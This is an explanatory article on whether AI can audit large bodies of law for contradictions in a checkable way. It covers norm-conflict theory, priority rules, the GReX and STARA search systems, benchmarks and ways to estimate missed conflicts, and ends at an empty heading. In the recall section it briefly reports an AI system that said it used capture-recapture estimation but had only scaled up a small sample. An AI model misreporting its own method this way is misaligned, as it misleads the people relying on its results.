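# Can AI find contradictions in large bodies of law and treaties in a form people can check?

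## What counts as a contradiction in law

A contradiction audit is a search through a body of law for rules that conflict, meaning rules that nobody can follow together or that give the same case different legal results. Lawyers have always done this by hand for the few provisions relevant to a client's problem or a draft bill. A whole tax code or network of treaties is too large for anyone to read in full, and researchers have begun to use AI for parts of the job. A search program picks out pairs of provisions that may conflict. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write and answer questions, then reads each pair. Some designs also rewrite the rules as logical formulas and run a solver, a program that decides whether the formulas can all be true together. A human reviewer then checks the possible conflicts that remain.

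The corpus is the whole set of texts that an audit covers, as in force on a stated date. Conflicts get into it through the ordinary way laws are written and maintained. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025), which tests its method on US tax law, cites interviews with government attorneys who had worked on tax bills over four decades. The attorneys described statutory language that builds up over the years, drafting under time pressure, and little interest in cleaning up the code afterwards.

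### Norms, and the facts that set them against each other

A provision is a numbered piece of legal text, such as an article, a section or a paragraph. A norm is a rule that the text states, and one provision may state several. In *Validity and Legal Conflicts* (1973), Munzer divides a duty-imposing norm into four parts: the people it addresses, the act it concerns, the circumstances in which it applies, and whether those people must perform the act or refrain from it. An obligation requires an act, a prohibition forbids it, and a permission allows it.

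A power, by contrast, lets someone change the legal position, for instance by making a will, a contract or a regulation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart treated powers separately because the rules on wills and contracts do not restrict anyone's freedom under threat of punishment. A person who botches a will has broken no law, but the will has no effect.

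"Parking is not forbidden here" may mean that a norm explicitly permits parking, or only that no norm forbids it. Munzer holds that only explicit permissions can conflict with other norms. If a country with no law on alcohol bans its sale, people would not say the ban conflicts with the earlier lack of one. A program that treats the absence of a prohibition as an explicit permission will therefore report a conflict for every new prohibition.

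Suppose one rule requires a business to keep every invoice for five years, and another requires it to delete any record that names a customer once the record is three years old. The rules conflict only for invoices that name a customer and are between three and five years old. Younger invoices don't have to be deleted yet, older ones no longer have to be kept, and the deletion rule doesn't apply to invoices that name no customer. A single four-year-old invoice to a Mrs Smith is enough to show the conflict. A concrete set of facts like this, for which the norms give incompatible results, is a witness case.

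In ordinary propositional logic, "if *p* then *q*" and "if *p* then not *q*" do not contradict each other. Together they are equivalent to "not *p*". Suppose *p* is "this invoice names a customer and is between three and five years old" and *q* is "the business keeps it". A program given only those two conditionals would correctly conclude that there are no such invoices. Ratti and Rodríguez argue in *On Coherence as a Formal Property of Normative Systems* that two conditional rules with opposite consequences make a legal system inconsistent only for the cases in which the condition holds. An audit therefore has to look for facts that meet the condition as well as for rules that conflict.

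Conflicts also differ in how far the two norms' cases overlap. *Kelsen on Derogation and Normative Conflicts* (Carpentier, 2020) uses a classification by the jurist Alf Ross. A conflict is total when both norms cover exactly the same cases, as when one rule bans vehicles from a park and another allows them in. It is total-partial when one norm covers all of the other's cases and more, as with a ban on vehicles and a permission for ambulances on duty. The conflict between the invoice rules is partial on both sides, because they share some cases but each also covers cases the other does not.

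Writers disagree about whether a prohibition and a permission conflict, since a person can comply with both by not doing the act. Carpentier counts the pair as a conflict because a judge cannot use both norms to justify a decision about someone who did act. Munzer mostly agrees, though he would normally say they conflict on a given occasion only if someone uses the permission. The judge's point of view is more useful for an audit, because people want to know their legal position before they act.

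### What an audit may report

The invoice rules are an example of incompatible duties, the most obvious kind of contradiction an audit can find. A second kind arises when the same facts lead to different results. Yadamsuren and colleagues use a case that the tax scholar Sarah Lawsky identified in section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which lets people exclude part of the gain from selling their home. A husband has lived in his house since 1996, his wife moves in when they marry in January 1999, and a year later they sell because her job has moved. For couples who only partly qualify, the statute reduces one of two dollar limits, "whichever is applicable", but does not make clear which one applies. The couple may exclude up to $500,000 on one reading and up to $375,000 on the other.

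A Treasury regulation has since settled the question by adding the spouses' separate limits together. Whether a finding is true can therefore depend on which texts the audit covers. An audit of the statute alone finds a conflict here, which should disappear once the audit includes the statute's regulations.

Another kind of finding concerns the rank of legal rules. To be valid, a rule must ordinarily come from a body with the authority to make it, through the required procedure, and must not conflict with a higher-ranking rule. A regulation can be invalid because it contradicts its parent statute or because the agency had no power over the subject. Araszkiewicz, Francesconi and Zurek, in *Identification of Contradictions in Regulation*, discuss a case that reached the EU's Court of Justice in 2006. An EU directive required an environmental assessment before the authorities gave planning permission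 for certain projects. The British rules allowed the assessment only at the stage of "outline" permission, and not later, when officials approved the details the outline had left open. Neither text expressly forbids what the other requires, so a reader can see the breach only by knowing that outline permission is narrower than planning permission.

Definitions therefore belong on the list too, but a definition by itself requires nothing of anyone. If one act defines a child as anyone under sixteen and another as anyone under eighteen, the difference causes a problem only when a norm that depends on both acts has to be applied to, say, a seventeen-year-old.

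The last kind is a clash of purposes, where people can follow both rules but it is hard to see why a legislature would want both. The American law professor Raff Donelson gives the fullest treatment of it.

### Donelson's four types

Donelson (2019), in *Legal Inconsistencies*, argues that scholars have concentrated on one type of inconsistency and neglected three others. The familiar type is the irreconcilable inconsistency between laws. A truancy law requires a student to be in school on Friday morning and a summons requires the same student to be in court. With no exception to either, the student cannot avoid breaking one of them while remaining in the jurisdiction. (The last condition is there because someone at a lecture pointed out to Donelson that one can always avoid non-compliance by suicide.)

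An inconsistency between two rules is reconcilable if people can comply with both by avoiding the activity or meeting the stricter standard. Donelson imagines a road with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour and a minimum speed of 60. Nobody can drive there lawfully, but people can comply by staying off the road. If one statute requires one witness for a will and another requires two, having two witnesses satisfies both. In the early 1950s, a court convicted Ira Cardiff, the president of a dried-food company, of refusing to let federal inspectors into his factory, although another section of the same act allowed inspection only with the owner's permission. Cardiff could have complied with both sections by letting the inspectors in, but the act punished him for using a right it had given him. He won on appeal.

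Donelson's remaining two types concern reasons. Two laws have inconsistent justifications when no coherent set of legally permissible reasons supports having both, as when one ordinance forbids visitors to cut down the trees in a park and another lets them burn the trees down. A law's justification may also be inconsistent with its execution, as when an agency orders factory inspections because it distrusts manufacturers, then lets the manufacturers inspect themselves without any guidance. The types overlap because, by Donelson's account, any two laws that conflict outright also have inconsistent justifications.

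Gueiros Dias's *Inconsistencies in Law* draws the boundary more narrowly, counting only contradictions and conflicts as inconsistencies proper and excluding norms that are logically compatible but work against each other. There is also a practical reason to keep such cases separate in an audit. To establish that the justifications for two laws clash, one has to show that no permissible reason reconciles the laws. Donelson's example is the American rule that punished possession of 5 grams of crack cocaine like 500 grams of powder. Even there, the argument depends on evidence that is not in the text of any statute, namely that government commissions had rejected the supposed differences between the drugs.

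Writers also use these labels differently, so a label from one paper may not fit another's definition. Yadamsuren and colleagues, following Lawsky, call the section 121 problem an irreconcilable inconsistency. It does not appear to be one by Donelson's test, because the couple could comply with the law by claiming the smaller exclusion or by not selling the house. Their problem is that a single phrase has two defensible readings, which matters a good deal to them.

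### Priority rules

Legal systems expect their norms to collide, and they have rules about which one prevails. Three are old enough to have Latin names. Under *lex superior* the higher norm prevails over the lower, so that a constitution defeats a statute and a statute defeats a regulation. Under *lex posterior* the later norm prevails over the earlier, and under *lex specialis* the more specific prevails over the more general. (Treaties have priority rules of their own.)

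These rules resolve most of the conflicts that a naive comparison of texts finds. The stock example is a park that bans vehicles but admits ambulances. Araszkiewicz and colleagues use it to show how a program detects a contradiction, then remark in a footnote that *lex specialis* easily solves it. The exception is not a drafting mistake. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) observes that statutes typically lay down a general rule and then add exceptions. Legislatures also declare in new laws that any earlier inconsistent norm is void, which is one reason Donelson expects irreconcilable inconsistencies to be short-lived. Judges remove more conflicts by distinguishing one set of facts from another. Cairns, in *Comments by John Cairns On Dan Klein’s Four Sets of Nonconflicting Rules*, describes this as a major part of a common-law judge's work and says that it renders conflicts "apparent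 rather than real".

However, the losing text may remain in the law. Carpentier argues that a priority rule tells a judge which norm to apply but does not strike out the other. His evidence is that when a legislature later repeals the winning statute, the earlier one applies again without being re-enacted. A program that compares only wording will keep finding the same pair. To dismiss it, the program or its user needs the rank, date and scope of each norm.

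Priority rules also vary between legal systems. British courts protect certain "constitutional statutes" against later ordinary ones, so the earlier law wins. Deciding which norm is more specific can require interpretation. Carpentier imagines one norm that punishes deliberate killing with thirty years in prison and another that exempts offenders with a psychological disorder. Neither set of cases contains the other, so strictly neither norm is more specific. Most lawyers would still treat the exemption as an exception to the rule on killing, because they read the exemption as many narrower norms, one for each crime.

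Two priority rules can conflict. Congress gave Native Americans a hiring preference at the Bureau of Indian Affairs in 1934, and in 1972 it banned racial discrimination across federal employment. The rule favoring later laws supported the ban, while the rule favoring more specific laws supported the preference. In *Morton v. Mancari* (1974) the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the preference. Two years later the Court repeated the principle that, without a clear intention to the contrary, a general statute does not override a specific one, "regardless of the priority of enactment". GAO's *Applicability of Senior Executive Service* (1979), a ruling from the audit office of the U.S. Congress, takes the same approach. It found that the Federal Reserve Board staff's older exemption from civil service law survived a general reform of 1978.

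That rule for ranking the rules has an exception for clear legislative intention, so the reviewer has to check the statute's history. In *Mancari*, the Court also held that the two statutes dealt with different problems and could coexist, so it may be unclear whether the Court resolved a conflict or found none.

### No vehicles in the park

It can be unclear what the words of a rule cover, although everything so far has assumed that people know. *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958) gives the standard example, a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates, toy cars, or aeroplanes. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and a surrounding "penumbra" of doubtful cases, in which a judge has to exercise discretion. Legal words are said to have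 open texture because their application is clear in some cases and arguable in others.

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied with the example of a military truck in perfect working order, put up in the park as a war memorial. Schauer (2008) explains in *Vehicles in the Park* that the truck plainly counts as a vehicle in ordinary talk, so it is not just another doubtful case. Fuller used it to argue that ordinary talk does not settle even the core cases, because one has to know what the rule is for.

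The invoice rules have the same weakness. Suppose the business blacks out Mrs Smith's name after three years and keeps the rest. If the blacked-out sheet still counts as "the invoice", the business has followed both rules and there was never a conflict. But if the purpose of keeping invoices is to let tax inspectors trace who bought what, the business has destroyed the part they need. Two competent lawyers could disagree about this, and applying logic to the word "invoice" won't settle it.

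Courts can reduce the doubt over time. Heydari and Leowald describe a theory by the philosopher John Horty in which each decision ranks the reasons for and against applying a word. If a court has held that a moped is a vehicle because it is fast enough to endanger pedestrians, even though people ride it for recreation, then a motor scooter with the same features is a vehicle too. An ambulance raises a reason that the moped court did not weigh, so a later court is free to decide either way. Heydari and Leowald expect fewer doubtful cases as precedents accumulate. That seems right for words that courts often interpret, but precedent helps less with obscure provisions that nobody has litigated, which will make up much of a large audit.

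### In the law, or in a reading of it?

Some legal philosophers have held that there are no contradictions in law to find, because a legal system cannot contain two valid norms that conflict. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen wrote in 1960 that a conflict of norms is "just as meaningless as a logical contradiction". Two years later he published the opposite view, that two conflicting norms are both valid until someone repeals one, whereas if two descriptions contradict each other, one was false from the start. Munzer found that Kelsen wavered even within the 1960 book. One passage in the English version allows that a norm and its opposite may both be valid, but the translator left out the last sentence of the German paragraph, which withdraws most of this claim.

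The later Kelsen still made an exception for norms of different rank. He thought a norm was valid only if its makers followed the norms above it, so he insisted that a constitution and an "unconstitutional" statute do not conflict. To explain how such statutes still operate, he supposed that the constitution tacitly authorises the legislature to depart from its terms. Carpentier rightly finds this idea strange, and points out that if unconstitutional statutes were void from the beginning, nobody would need a special court to remove them. Whether norms of different rank can conflict matters a good deal for audits, because a ministry would want to know when a regulation breaches its parent statute.

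Ronald Dworkin, the American legal philosopher, argued in 1967 that if two rules conflict, one of them cannot be valid, because a valid rule settles what the judge must do. Munzer replies that this confuses whether a rule is valid with whether a judge should apply it. On his account, a rule is valid if it passes tests of authority and procedure, and two rules can pass those tests and still conflict. Munzer's argument is stronger, and he notes that by 1972 Dworkin himself was describing conflicts between rules as emergencies and no longer flatly ruling them out.

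Dworkin's later book *Law's Empire* (1986) raises a harder problem. It holds that the law consists in the best interpretation of a community's legal practice, in light of the values that justify it. On that view, an interpreter presumably has to try to resolve a clash between two texts, and a conflict that remains may only show that the interpretation is incomplete.

In *Sobre el concepto de orden jurídico*, the Argentine theorists Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin start from the common idea that every norm belongs to a larger set, the legal order. Their approach, as Ratti and Rodríguez set it out, separates a norm ("no parking here") from a statement about norms ("this city's bylaws contain a norm against parking here"). Theorists dispute whether norms can be true or false, but a statement that a particular set contains a norm can be, so we can answer whether the set is inconsistent.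 If it contains both a norm forbidding an act and a norm permitting it, it is inconsistent about that act, and saying so involves no contradiction. If it contains neither norm, it has a gap.

This leaves open how to derive the norms in *S* from legal texts. Araszkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that every representation of a provision in their model is an interpretation of that provision. A careful auditor therefore claims only that particular texts, as in force on a given date and under a given reading, produce incompatible results for given facts. A follower of Dworkin can accept that the texts conflict under that reading but reject the reading itself.

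### What "checkable" means

Heydari and Leowald call a legal AI system auditable if a human reviewer can inspect, at each step, which rule the system applied, to which facts, and with what result. Their standard applies to the system's reasoning, but a standard for individual findings is more useful when a search may produce thousands of them. A finding is checkable if a competent reviewer can confirm or reject it from the materials supplied, with much less work than it took to find.

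A competent reviewer is trained in the relevant law, including its rules on which provision takes priority. The materials must allow the reviewer to reject a reported contradiction as well as confirm it, because a report that can only persuade can't be tested. Checking a pair of provisions takes much less work than searching for one. A corpus of 10,000 provisions contains almost 50 million pairs, but a reviewer can check the invoice conflict in a few minutes, given the two provisions, their dates and rank, and Mrs Smith's four-year-old invoice. That time doesn't depend on how the pair was found or how well the program that found it reasons.

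Some claims are difficult or impossible to check this way. The reviewer can confirm that two norms conflict over the invoice, but the two texts don't show whether a third provision resolves the conflict, as the Treasury regulation did for section 121. Confirming a clash of purposes requires a judgment about every permissible reason for a law. The claim that a corpus contains no further conflicts cannot be checked this way at all, because the only direct test is to search again.

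## Searching a body of law for provisions that may conflict

The acts of South Korea's parliament contain 79,615 articles. Comparing every article with every other would mean examining about 3.17 billion pairs (79,615 × 79,614 ÷ 2). At one second per pair, a person working without stopping would need about 100 years.

Some conflicts arise only when three provisions apply together. Suppose one rule requires a shop to open on at least one day of every weekend, a second forbids it to open on Saturdays and a third forbids it to open on Sundays. The shop can comply with any two of these rules but not all three, so a search that compares provisions two at a time will miss the conflict. Checking every set of three articles in the Korean acts would mean checking about 84 trillion sets.

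At least for pairs, cost is less of an obstacle than one might expect from these numbers. *CaseFacts* (2026), a dataset for checking claims about court rulings, calls comparing 25 million pairs of cases computationally infeasible for language models. But Baker, Kuo and Pollas (2026) report in *Policy Central* that they paid about three cents per thousand pairs to have an inexpensive open model label short passages of police rules. At that price, labeling all the Korean pairs would cost roughly $100,000. False alarms are the bigger problem, since a model that wrongly flagged one pair in a thousand would give reviewers more than three million of them to check.

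Audits therefore usually begin with a search for possible conflicts, called candidate pairs. Recall is the share of real conflicts that the search reports, and precision is the share of reported conflicts that are real. Recall matters more at this stage, because a later step can remove a false candidate but cannot recover a pair the search missed.

### Preparing the text

An audit needs the law as in force on a stated date, which can be hard to get. *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes* (Prior, Hof and colleagues, 2025) explains that Germany has no authoritative archive of past versions of its federal statutes. The official gazette publishes each amendment as a set of instructions ("replace 3,000 with 5,000"), and someone has to apply them to the old text. In October 2019 a German administrative court banned evening and Sunday afternoon matches at SC Freiburg's new stadium,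 mistakenly relying on noise limits that a revised regulation had replaced two years earlier. An audit that mixed up the two versions might report a conflict between the old limits and the new ones.

Prior and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, apply 908 amendments to four major German codes. Its text matched the correct version exactly in 50.3% of cases. For chains averaging nearly three amendments, the figure fell to 20.5%. Newer models would probably do better, and most of the inexact versions that a legal expert reviewed needed only trivial corrections. But a trivial correction may mean changing a number, and a wrong number is enough to create or hide a conflict.

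The program also needs the definitions and cross-references that give a provision its meaning. *What Is the Law?*, by Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, gives an example from the US Code. One numbered item in a list is only a phrase about "efficiencies or cost savings" from transferring agencies to "the Corporation", and by itself it requires nothing of anyone. The list's opening words, some lines above, make the item part of a plan that the President had to send to Congress, and a definition elsewhere identifies the Corporation as the US International Development Finance Corporation. A program that splits the code into pieces and processes each one separately will not have the information to determine who has to do what.

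Ordinary software faults can harm a search as much as legal subtleties can. Policy Central searches a US police department's written rules for conflicts and duplication. When Baker and colleagues first tested its more thorough search on 127 pairs of related passages, the software lost 67 of them before any model read them. Parts of split PDF files had overwritten each other, short passages had been dropped, and some batches of text had been cut off. The team found the faults because they knew which pairs to expect and traced where each one had gone, whereas a user without such a list would only have seen a shorter report.

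### GReX and the opium articles

*GReX* (An, Rhim and Kim, 2025) describes a search built to find conflicts and tests it on Korean criminal law. The user supplies one article, and the program ranks other articles by how likely they are to conflict with it.

Under their definition, two rules conflict if they lead to different legal results and the conditions of one include the conditions of the other. Two articles conflict if they contain conflicting rules. In their main example, article 201 of the Criminal Act punishes taking opium with up to five years in prison, and article 205 punishes possessing it with up to one year in prison or a fine. Someone who smokes opium also possesses it, so both articles apply. Article 60 of the Narcotics Control Act also covers the smoker, because it punishes the use of "narcotic drugs" with up to ten years in prison or a fine. A reader has to go to article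 2 of that act to learn that narcotic drugs include opium.

The search begins with a language model that turns each article into a vector, a list of numbers, so that articles with similar text get similar vectors. The model does this once for each article, and the program can then quickly find the hundred or so articles whose vectors are closest to that of the user's article. Starting from article 201, this first retrieval finds article 205. It misses article 60 but returns another article of the same act, 58-2, which punishes people who give cannabis to minors. Criminal statutes repeat so many phrases that similar wording is a poor guide to whether two articles cover the same conduct.

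A second model then reads the user's article together with each retrieved article and scores the pair. This step, called reranking, is slower because the model has to read every pair afresh, so the program applies it only to the shortlist.

Next, the program expands the shortlist by adding any article that appears in a list of known conflicts with a high-scoring article. For example, article 205 scores well against article 201, and the list records a conflict between articles 205 and 60, so the program adds article 60. An and colleagues justify this step with their data. When one article conflicted with a second and the second with a third, the first and third also conflicted 70.4% of the time, compared with 9.4% for labelled pairs in general.

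The last step uses a graph of 192,974 articles, including those of decrees and other lower-ranking rules, with 339,666 links between articles where one cites the other. A model called a graph neural network blends each article's vector with those of its neighbours, then repeats the process, so that a vector can include information from articles two citations away. The vector for article 60 can therefore include some information from the definition of narcotic drugs. The program combines the similarity of the blended vectors with the second model's score for the two texts, and sorts the shortlist by the result.

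To train and test the system, An and colleagues labelled 392 conflicting pairs and 3,782 other pairs. They set aside a fifth of the pairs for testing, which gave them 89 articles as queries. Each query had an average of 1.69 conflicts to find among the 79,615 articles. The table compares GReX with the standard method, which retrieves and reranks without the expansion or the graph.

| Measure over the first 50 results | Standard method | GReX | Relative gain |
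|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 57.7% | 76.7% | 32.8% |
| F1 (combines precision and recall) | 3.7% | 5.1% | 39.8% |
| nDCG (rewards placing conflicts near the top) | 26.1% | 37.8% | 44.8% |

The F1 score is very low, partly because of how the test is designed. With fewer than two conflicts to find, a list of 50 must consist mostly of other articles, so even a perfect search would score only about 6.5%. A reviewer who read all 50 results would find about 1.3 conflicts, which is a lot of reading to check one article but far less than reading the other 79,614.

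### What GReX counts as a conflict

The definition includes many pairs that no legislature would want to fix. One of the conflicts in the test is between the crime of taking a hostage to coerce someone, which carries at least three years in prison, and the crime of murdering the hostage, which carries death or life imprisonment. The second article covers a more serious version of the first crime, as the drafters of the Korean law intended. The definition also counts a rule and its exception as a conflict. *A Method for Detecting Legal Article Competition for Korean Criminal Law* (2024), an earlier version of the work, called the relation "competition", which seems a better name.

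Priority rules settle the opium example as well. Article 60, from 2000, prevails over article 201, from 1953, because it is later, and article 201 prevails over article 205 because it is more specific. An and colleagues acknowledge that drafters write some articles with such overlaps in mind. A user looking for mistakes in the law would have to filter out these pairs afterwards.

The definition counts a conflict only when one rule's conditions include the other's. It therefore misses conflicts that an audit should find, such as the one between the invoice rules, whose conditions only partly overlap. The test also excludes decrees from the articles the program can return, so it doesn't show whether the program can find regulations that breach their parent statute.

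The method needs known conflicts both to train the second model and to expand the shortlist. When An and colleagues expanded the shortlist using conflicts predicted by their own model instead, the nDCG score fell from 37.8% to 32.2%, still above the standard method's 26.1%. They didn't test the system without labelled conflicts for training. Korean criminal law was a convenient place to begin because scholars had already studied its overlaps at length, but a ministry auditing its fisheries regulations would probably have no list of known conflicts.

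GReX's recall of 76.7% means that it found about three-quarters of the conflicts that An and colleagues had labelled, not of all the conflicts in Korean criminal law. They chose a pair of articles to label only if one cited the other, both came from acts about crimes, or the first-stage model rated their texts as similar. The test therefore excluded pairs with none of these features, which are also the kind a search is most likely to miss.

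### Conflicts that do not look alike

A search that relies on similar text can miss conflicts, as the police rules in Policy Central show. One rule in the department's library forbids narcotics officers from wearing a uniform off duty, and another requires officers to wear a uniform on extra-duty jobs. A narcotics officer who takes such a job cannot follow both. Yet neither rule's passage was among the 20 most similar to the other's, out of 19,737 in the library. The rules share one subject, but each appears in a passage that covers many other matters.

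Baker and colleagues measured the loss by testing their models twice, once with both passages supplied and once when the system had to find them. The similarity search returned the conflicting passage among its first ten results 57% of the time. After a language model judged the results, the estimated recall was 42%. Trying other retrieval methods and other models made little difference. These figures are based on only 26 conflicts, of which 14 were usable for measuring retrieval, so they could easily be off by ten points or more.

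In the team's alternative to using similarity, a model first rewrites one document as a list of single-sentence requirements. A cheap model then compares every section of another document with the whole list and flags anything that might be related, and a stronger model checks each flag. Each call compares one section with many requirements, so the cost grows with the number of sections rather than the number of section-requirement pairs. Comparing a document of 54 requirements with two others totaling 885 sections took two and a half minutes and cost $1.60.

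This search found 16 of the 26 conflicts, or 62%. When the models were given the right section and a list of only 16 requirements that included the right one, they identified 23. Of the ten conflicts that the full search missed, the cheap model failed to flag six and the stronger model rejected or mislabelled four. Evidently, a model that reads everything can still miss conflicts when it has to consider hundreds of requirements at once. Baker and colleagues tell police departments that a report showing no conflicts is not evidence that their library has none.

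### Surveys of a subject

Another approach starts from a question about the law instead of from a provision. Researchers at Stanford built the Statutory Research Assistant, or STARA, to compile statutory surveys, which are lists of every provision on a given subject. A user might ask for all the provisions that create a federal crime. Lawyers at the US Justice Department tried to count them in 1982, and after two years could only guess that there were about 3,000.

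STARA splits a legal code into its smallest numbered units and regroups them into passages of about a thousand words. It adds to each passage the headings above it, the definitions of any defined terms, and the beginning or end of any sentence that runs across several units. The user describes what to look for, and a language model helps turn the description into detailed criteria. A keyword filter usually reduces the code to several thousand passages, though the user can switch it off. The model then checks whether each remaining passage meets the criteria and generates an explanation.

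Surani and colleagues tested STARA against three human-compiled surveys. The most thorough existing list of federal crimes contained 1,469 provisions. STARA found 99.8% of them and returned 514 others. It also found 99.5% of the 1,449 sections known to require reports to Congress and returned 5,365 more. In San Francisco, it found all 111 known city commissions and returned 33 more. The researchers read 50 randomly chosen results from each task and judged 94% to 98% of them correct.

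The added context mainly improved precision. When the model read raw text with basic instructions, it still found 99% of the known crimes, but only 58% of its results were crimes. Better instructions raised this to 76%, and attaching the missing parts of sentences raised it to 96%. Surani and colleagues report that STARA found seven times as many provisions as the best commercial tool available at the time, Google's Gemini Deep Research. A tool from the legal publisher Westlaw cited 121 provisions that do not exist.

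STARA finds relevant provisions but does not judge whether they conflict. Someone still has to compare them, though a survey makes that task much smaller, since 200 provisions form only 19,900 pairs. A survey could also catch conflicts that a similarity search would miss. A request for every rule on how long businesses must keep records, or when they must delete them, should find both invoice rules even if their wording is very different. But a person has to think of the question, and some conflicts arise between subjects that nobody would think to survey together.

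### When the answer key is wrong

Every year, lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend about six months comparing the states' unemployment insurance laws and publish the results in some 200 pages of tables. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, turned those tables into a set of questions and answers called LaborBench. One question is whether a given state can recover food stamp debts by deducting them from a person's unemployment benefits. Such questions test whether a system can find a rule and read it correctly, but not whether it can tell if the rule conflicts with another.

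In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested STARA and commercial tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis on 1,647 yes-or-no questions from LaborBench. Some of the researchers had also worked on STARA. Judged by the department's tables, STARA answered 83% correctly, Lexis+ AI 64% and Westlaw AI 58%. A program that always answered yes would have scored 50%. Westlaw AI came fairly close to always answering yes, so it found 91% of the rules in the tables, but half of its yes answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the rules.

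In 181 cases STARA answered yes where the tables indicated no. The researchers read the statutes behind all 181 and concluded that STARA was right in 135 of them, because the department's attorneys had missed the provision. West Virginia's code, for example, does allow the deduction for food stamp debts. Another 44 answers were reasoning errors, and the last two cited the wrong state's law. Many of the 44 involved expired rules that were still printed in the code, such as a Michigan benefit formula for claims beginning before October 2000. Expired rules could also cause errors in a contradiction audit, because a formula that no longer applies to anyone can look as if it conflicts with the current one.

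With these corrections, STARA's accuracy rises from 83% to 92%. The higher figure isn't comparable to the commercial tools' scores, because Afane and colleagues did not check those tools' answers as fully. On three sample questions, they found that 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false positives were correct, as were 3 of Lexis's 8. A full review would raise both tools' scores somewhat, though probably not enough to close the gap with STARA.

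The researchers could confirm the 135 provisions by looking up the statute STARA had cited for each. STARA gave no citations for its 69 misses. About a third of the misses came from two questions, apparently because the keyword filter had removed provisions with unusual wording. Some others occurred because the state had put its rule in a regulation, and STARA had searched only statutes. Nobody rechecked the cases where both STARA and the department had found nothing.

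### Estimating what a search missed

One way to measure recall is to plant conflicts and see how many the search finds. Suppose an auditor inserts 40 contradictory provisions into a copy of a code, and the search finds 30, or 75%. If it also finds 60 real conflicts, and finds real ones as easily as planted ones, the code contains about 80 real conflicts and the search has missed about 20. Planting conflicts takes little work now that models can write them. *LegalWiz* (2025), for instance, generates legal-style documents with contradictions built in. But planted conflicts are limited to those a person or model can imagine, and real ones often arise because nobody foresaw how two provisions would interact. The planted ones may therefore be easier to find, which would make the recall estimate too high.

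An auditor can also examine a small part of the material completely. *ABCD-LINK* (2025), a study of how to label links between documents, does this for about a tenth of two of its collections. A random tenth of the provisions contains only about a hundredth of the possible pairs, so for contradictions it would be better to choose a few provisions at random and compare each with the entire code. Since conflicts are rare, even this might find too few to support a reliable estimate.

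It takes less work to recheck some of the candidates that the audit rejected. For *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a review of research on software flaws, a second reader rechecked 122 of 591 rejected papers and restored seven. The review estimates from this that its screening kept 98.6% of the eligible papers its searches had returned. It notes that this figure doesn't account for papers the searches missed. In a contradiction audit, the pairs that the search missed are usually a greater worry than those wrongly rejected.

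Comparing two independent searches can help estimate how many conflicts both missed. Suppose the first search finds 60 real conflicts, the second finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The first search has found 30 of the second's 50, or 60%. If the second list is a fair sample of all the conflicts, the first search has found about 60% of the total, so there are about 100 conflicts. Together the searches have found 80 (60 + 50 − 30), so both have missed about 20. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake. The counts must include only confirmed conflicts, since false alarms would distort the estimate.

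The estimate is reliable only if the searches are independent. Suppose there are 100 conflicts, but both searches are good at finding those between similarly worded provisions and bad at finding the rest. They may still find 60 and 50, but with 45 in common. The formula then gives 60 × 50 ÷ 45, or about 67. The auditor has found 65 conflicts and concludes that about two are missing, when 35 are. Conflicts that neither search could find don't affect the estimate.

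LaborBench provides real figures for this calculation. STARA's published scores imply that it and the Labor Department agreed on about 570 yes answers. STARA also found 135 that the department's attorneys had missed, and it missed 69 that they had found. If the two had worked independently, they would both have missed about 16 more (135 × 69 ÷ 570). The true number is probably higher, because unusual wording seems to have caused both to miss answers. Surani and colleagues give a similar warning about their recall figures, noting that human researchers also use keyword searches and so may overlook the same provisions as STARA.

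Two language models are likely to resemble each other even more closely. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Neither study tested legal search, but models that fail on the same questions probably also overlook many of the same conflicts.

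A test built with the same model as the search can miss the same provisions. Baker and colleagues used Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to extract both the requirements for their search and the claims for their test. The search requirements omitted the sentence "Sworn personnel work ten hours a day, four days a week", apparently because it describes a schedule and contains no "shall" or "must". The team noticed the omission because the sentence was in the test. If Haiku had missed it there too, the omission would not have affected the score.

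An auditor can reduce the problem by combining searches that work in different ways. One might follow citations, another might compare every section with a list of requirements, and a lawyer might search a few chapters without seeing the results of either. The auditor should also publish the size of each list and the overlap, so that a reviewer can recalculate the estimate. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes an AI system that had to estimate the size of several overlapping document collections by capture-recapture. The system named that method in its work but had only scaled up a small sample. Shared blind spots nearly always lower the estimate, so a figure of 20 missed conflicts should be read as "probably at least 20".

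## Asking a language model whether two provisions conflict

The simplest way to test a candidate pair found by a search is to show it to a language model and ask whether the two provisions conflict. Given the invoice rules, a model might answer that they conflict because a business would have to both keep and delete a four-year-old invoice that names a customer. A reviewer can check this answer against the two texts because it includes a reason.

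Published prompts are short. In *Clash-of-Leges*, Italiani, Moro and Ragazzi (2025) tell the model that it is an expert judge of the Italian Constitutional Court, give it two articles, and accept only YES or NO. A separate prompt asks for an explanation of up to two sentences. The prompt in *LegalWiz* asks for a verdict, a brief reason and a confidence score from 0 to 1. Neither approach supplies any definitions or exceptions in other provisions, so the model can't take them into account unless it recalls them from its training.

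Researchers score the verdicts by comparing them with labels that people have given the same pairs, then calculating precision and recall. Explanations are harder to score. Italiani and colleagues measured how closely each explanation matched the court's wording, and also had GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, rate its accuracy from 0 to 5. In English, small models trained on the dataset came closest to the court's wording, but larger general models received higher accuracy ratings, so similarity to the court's wording appears to be a poor measure of legal accuracy.

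### Conflicts that courts and experts have confirmed

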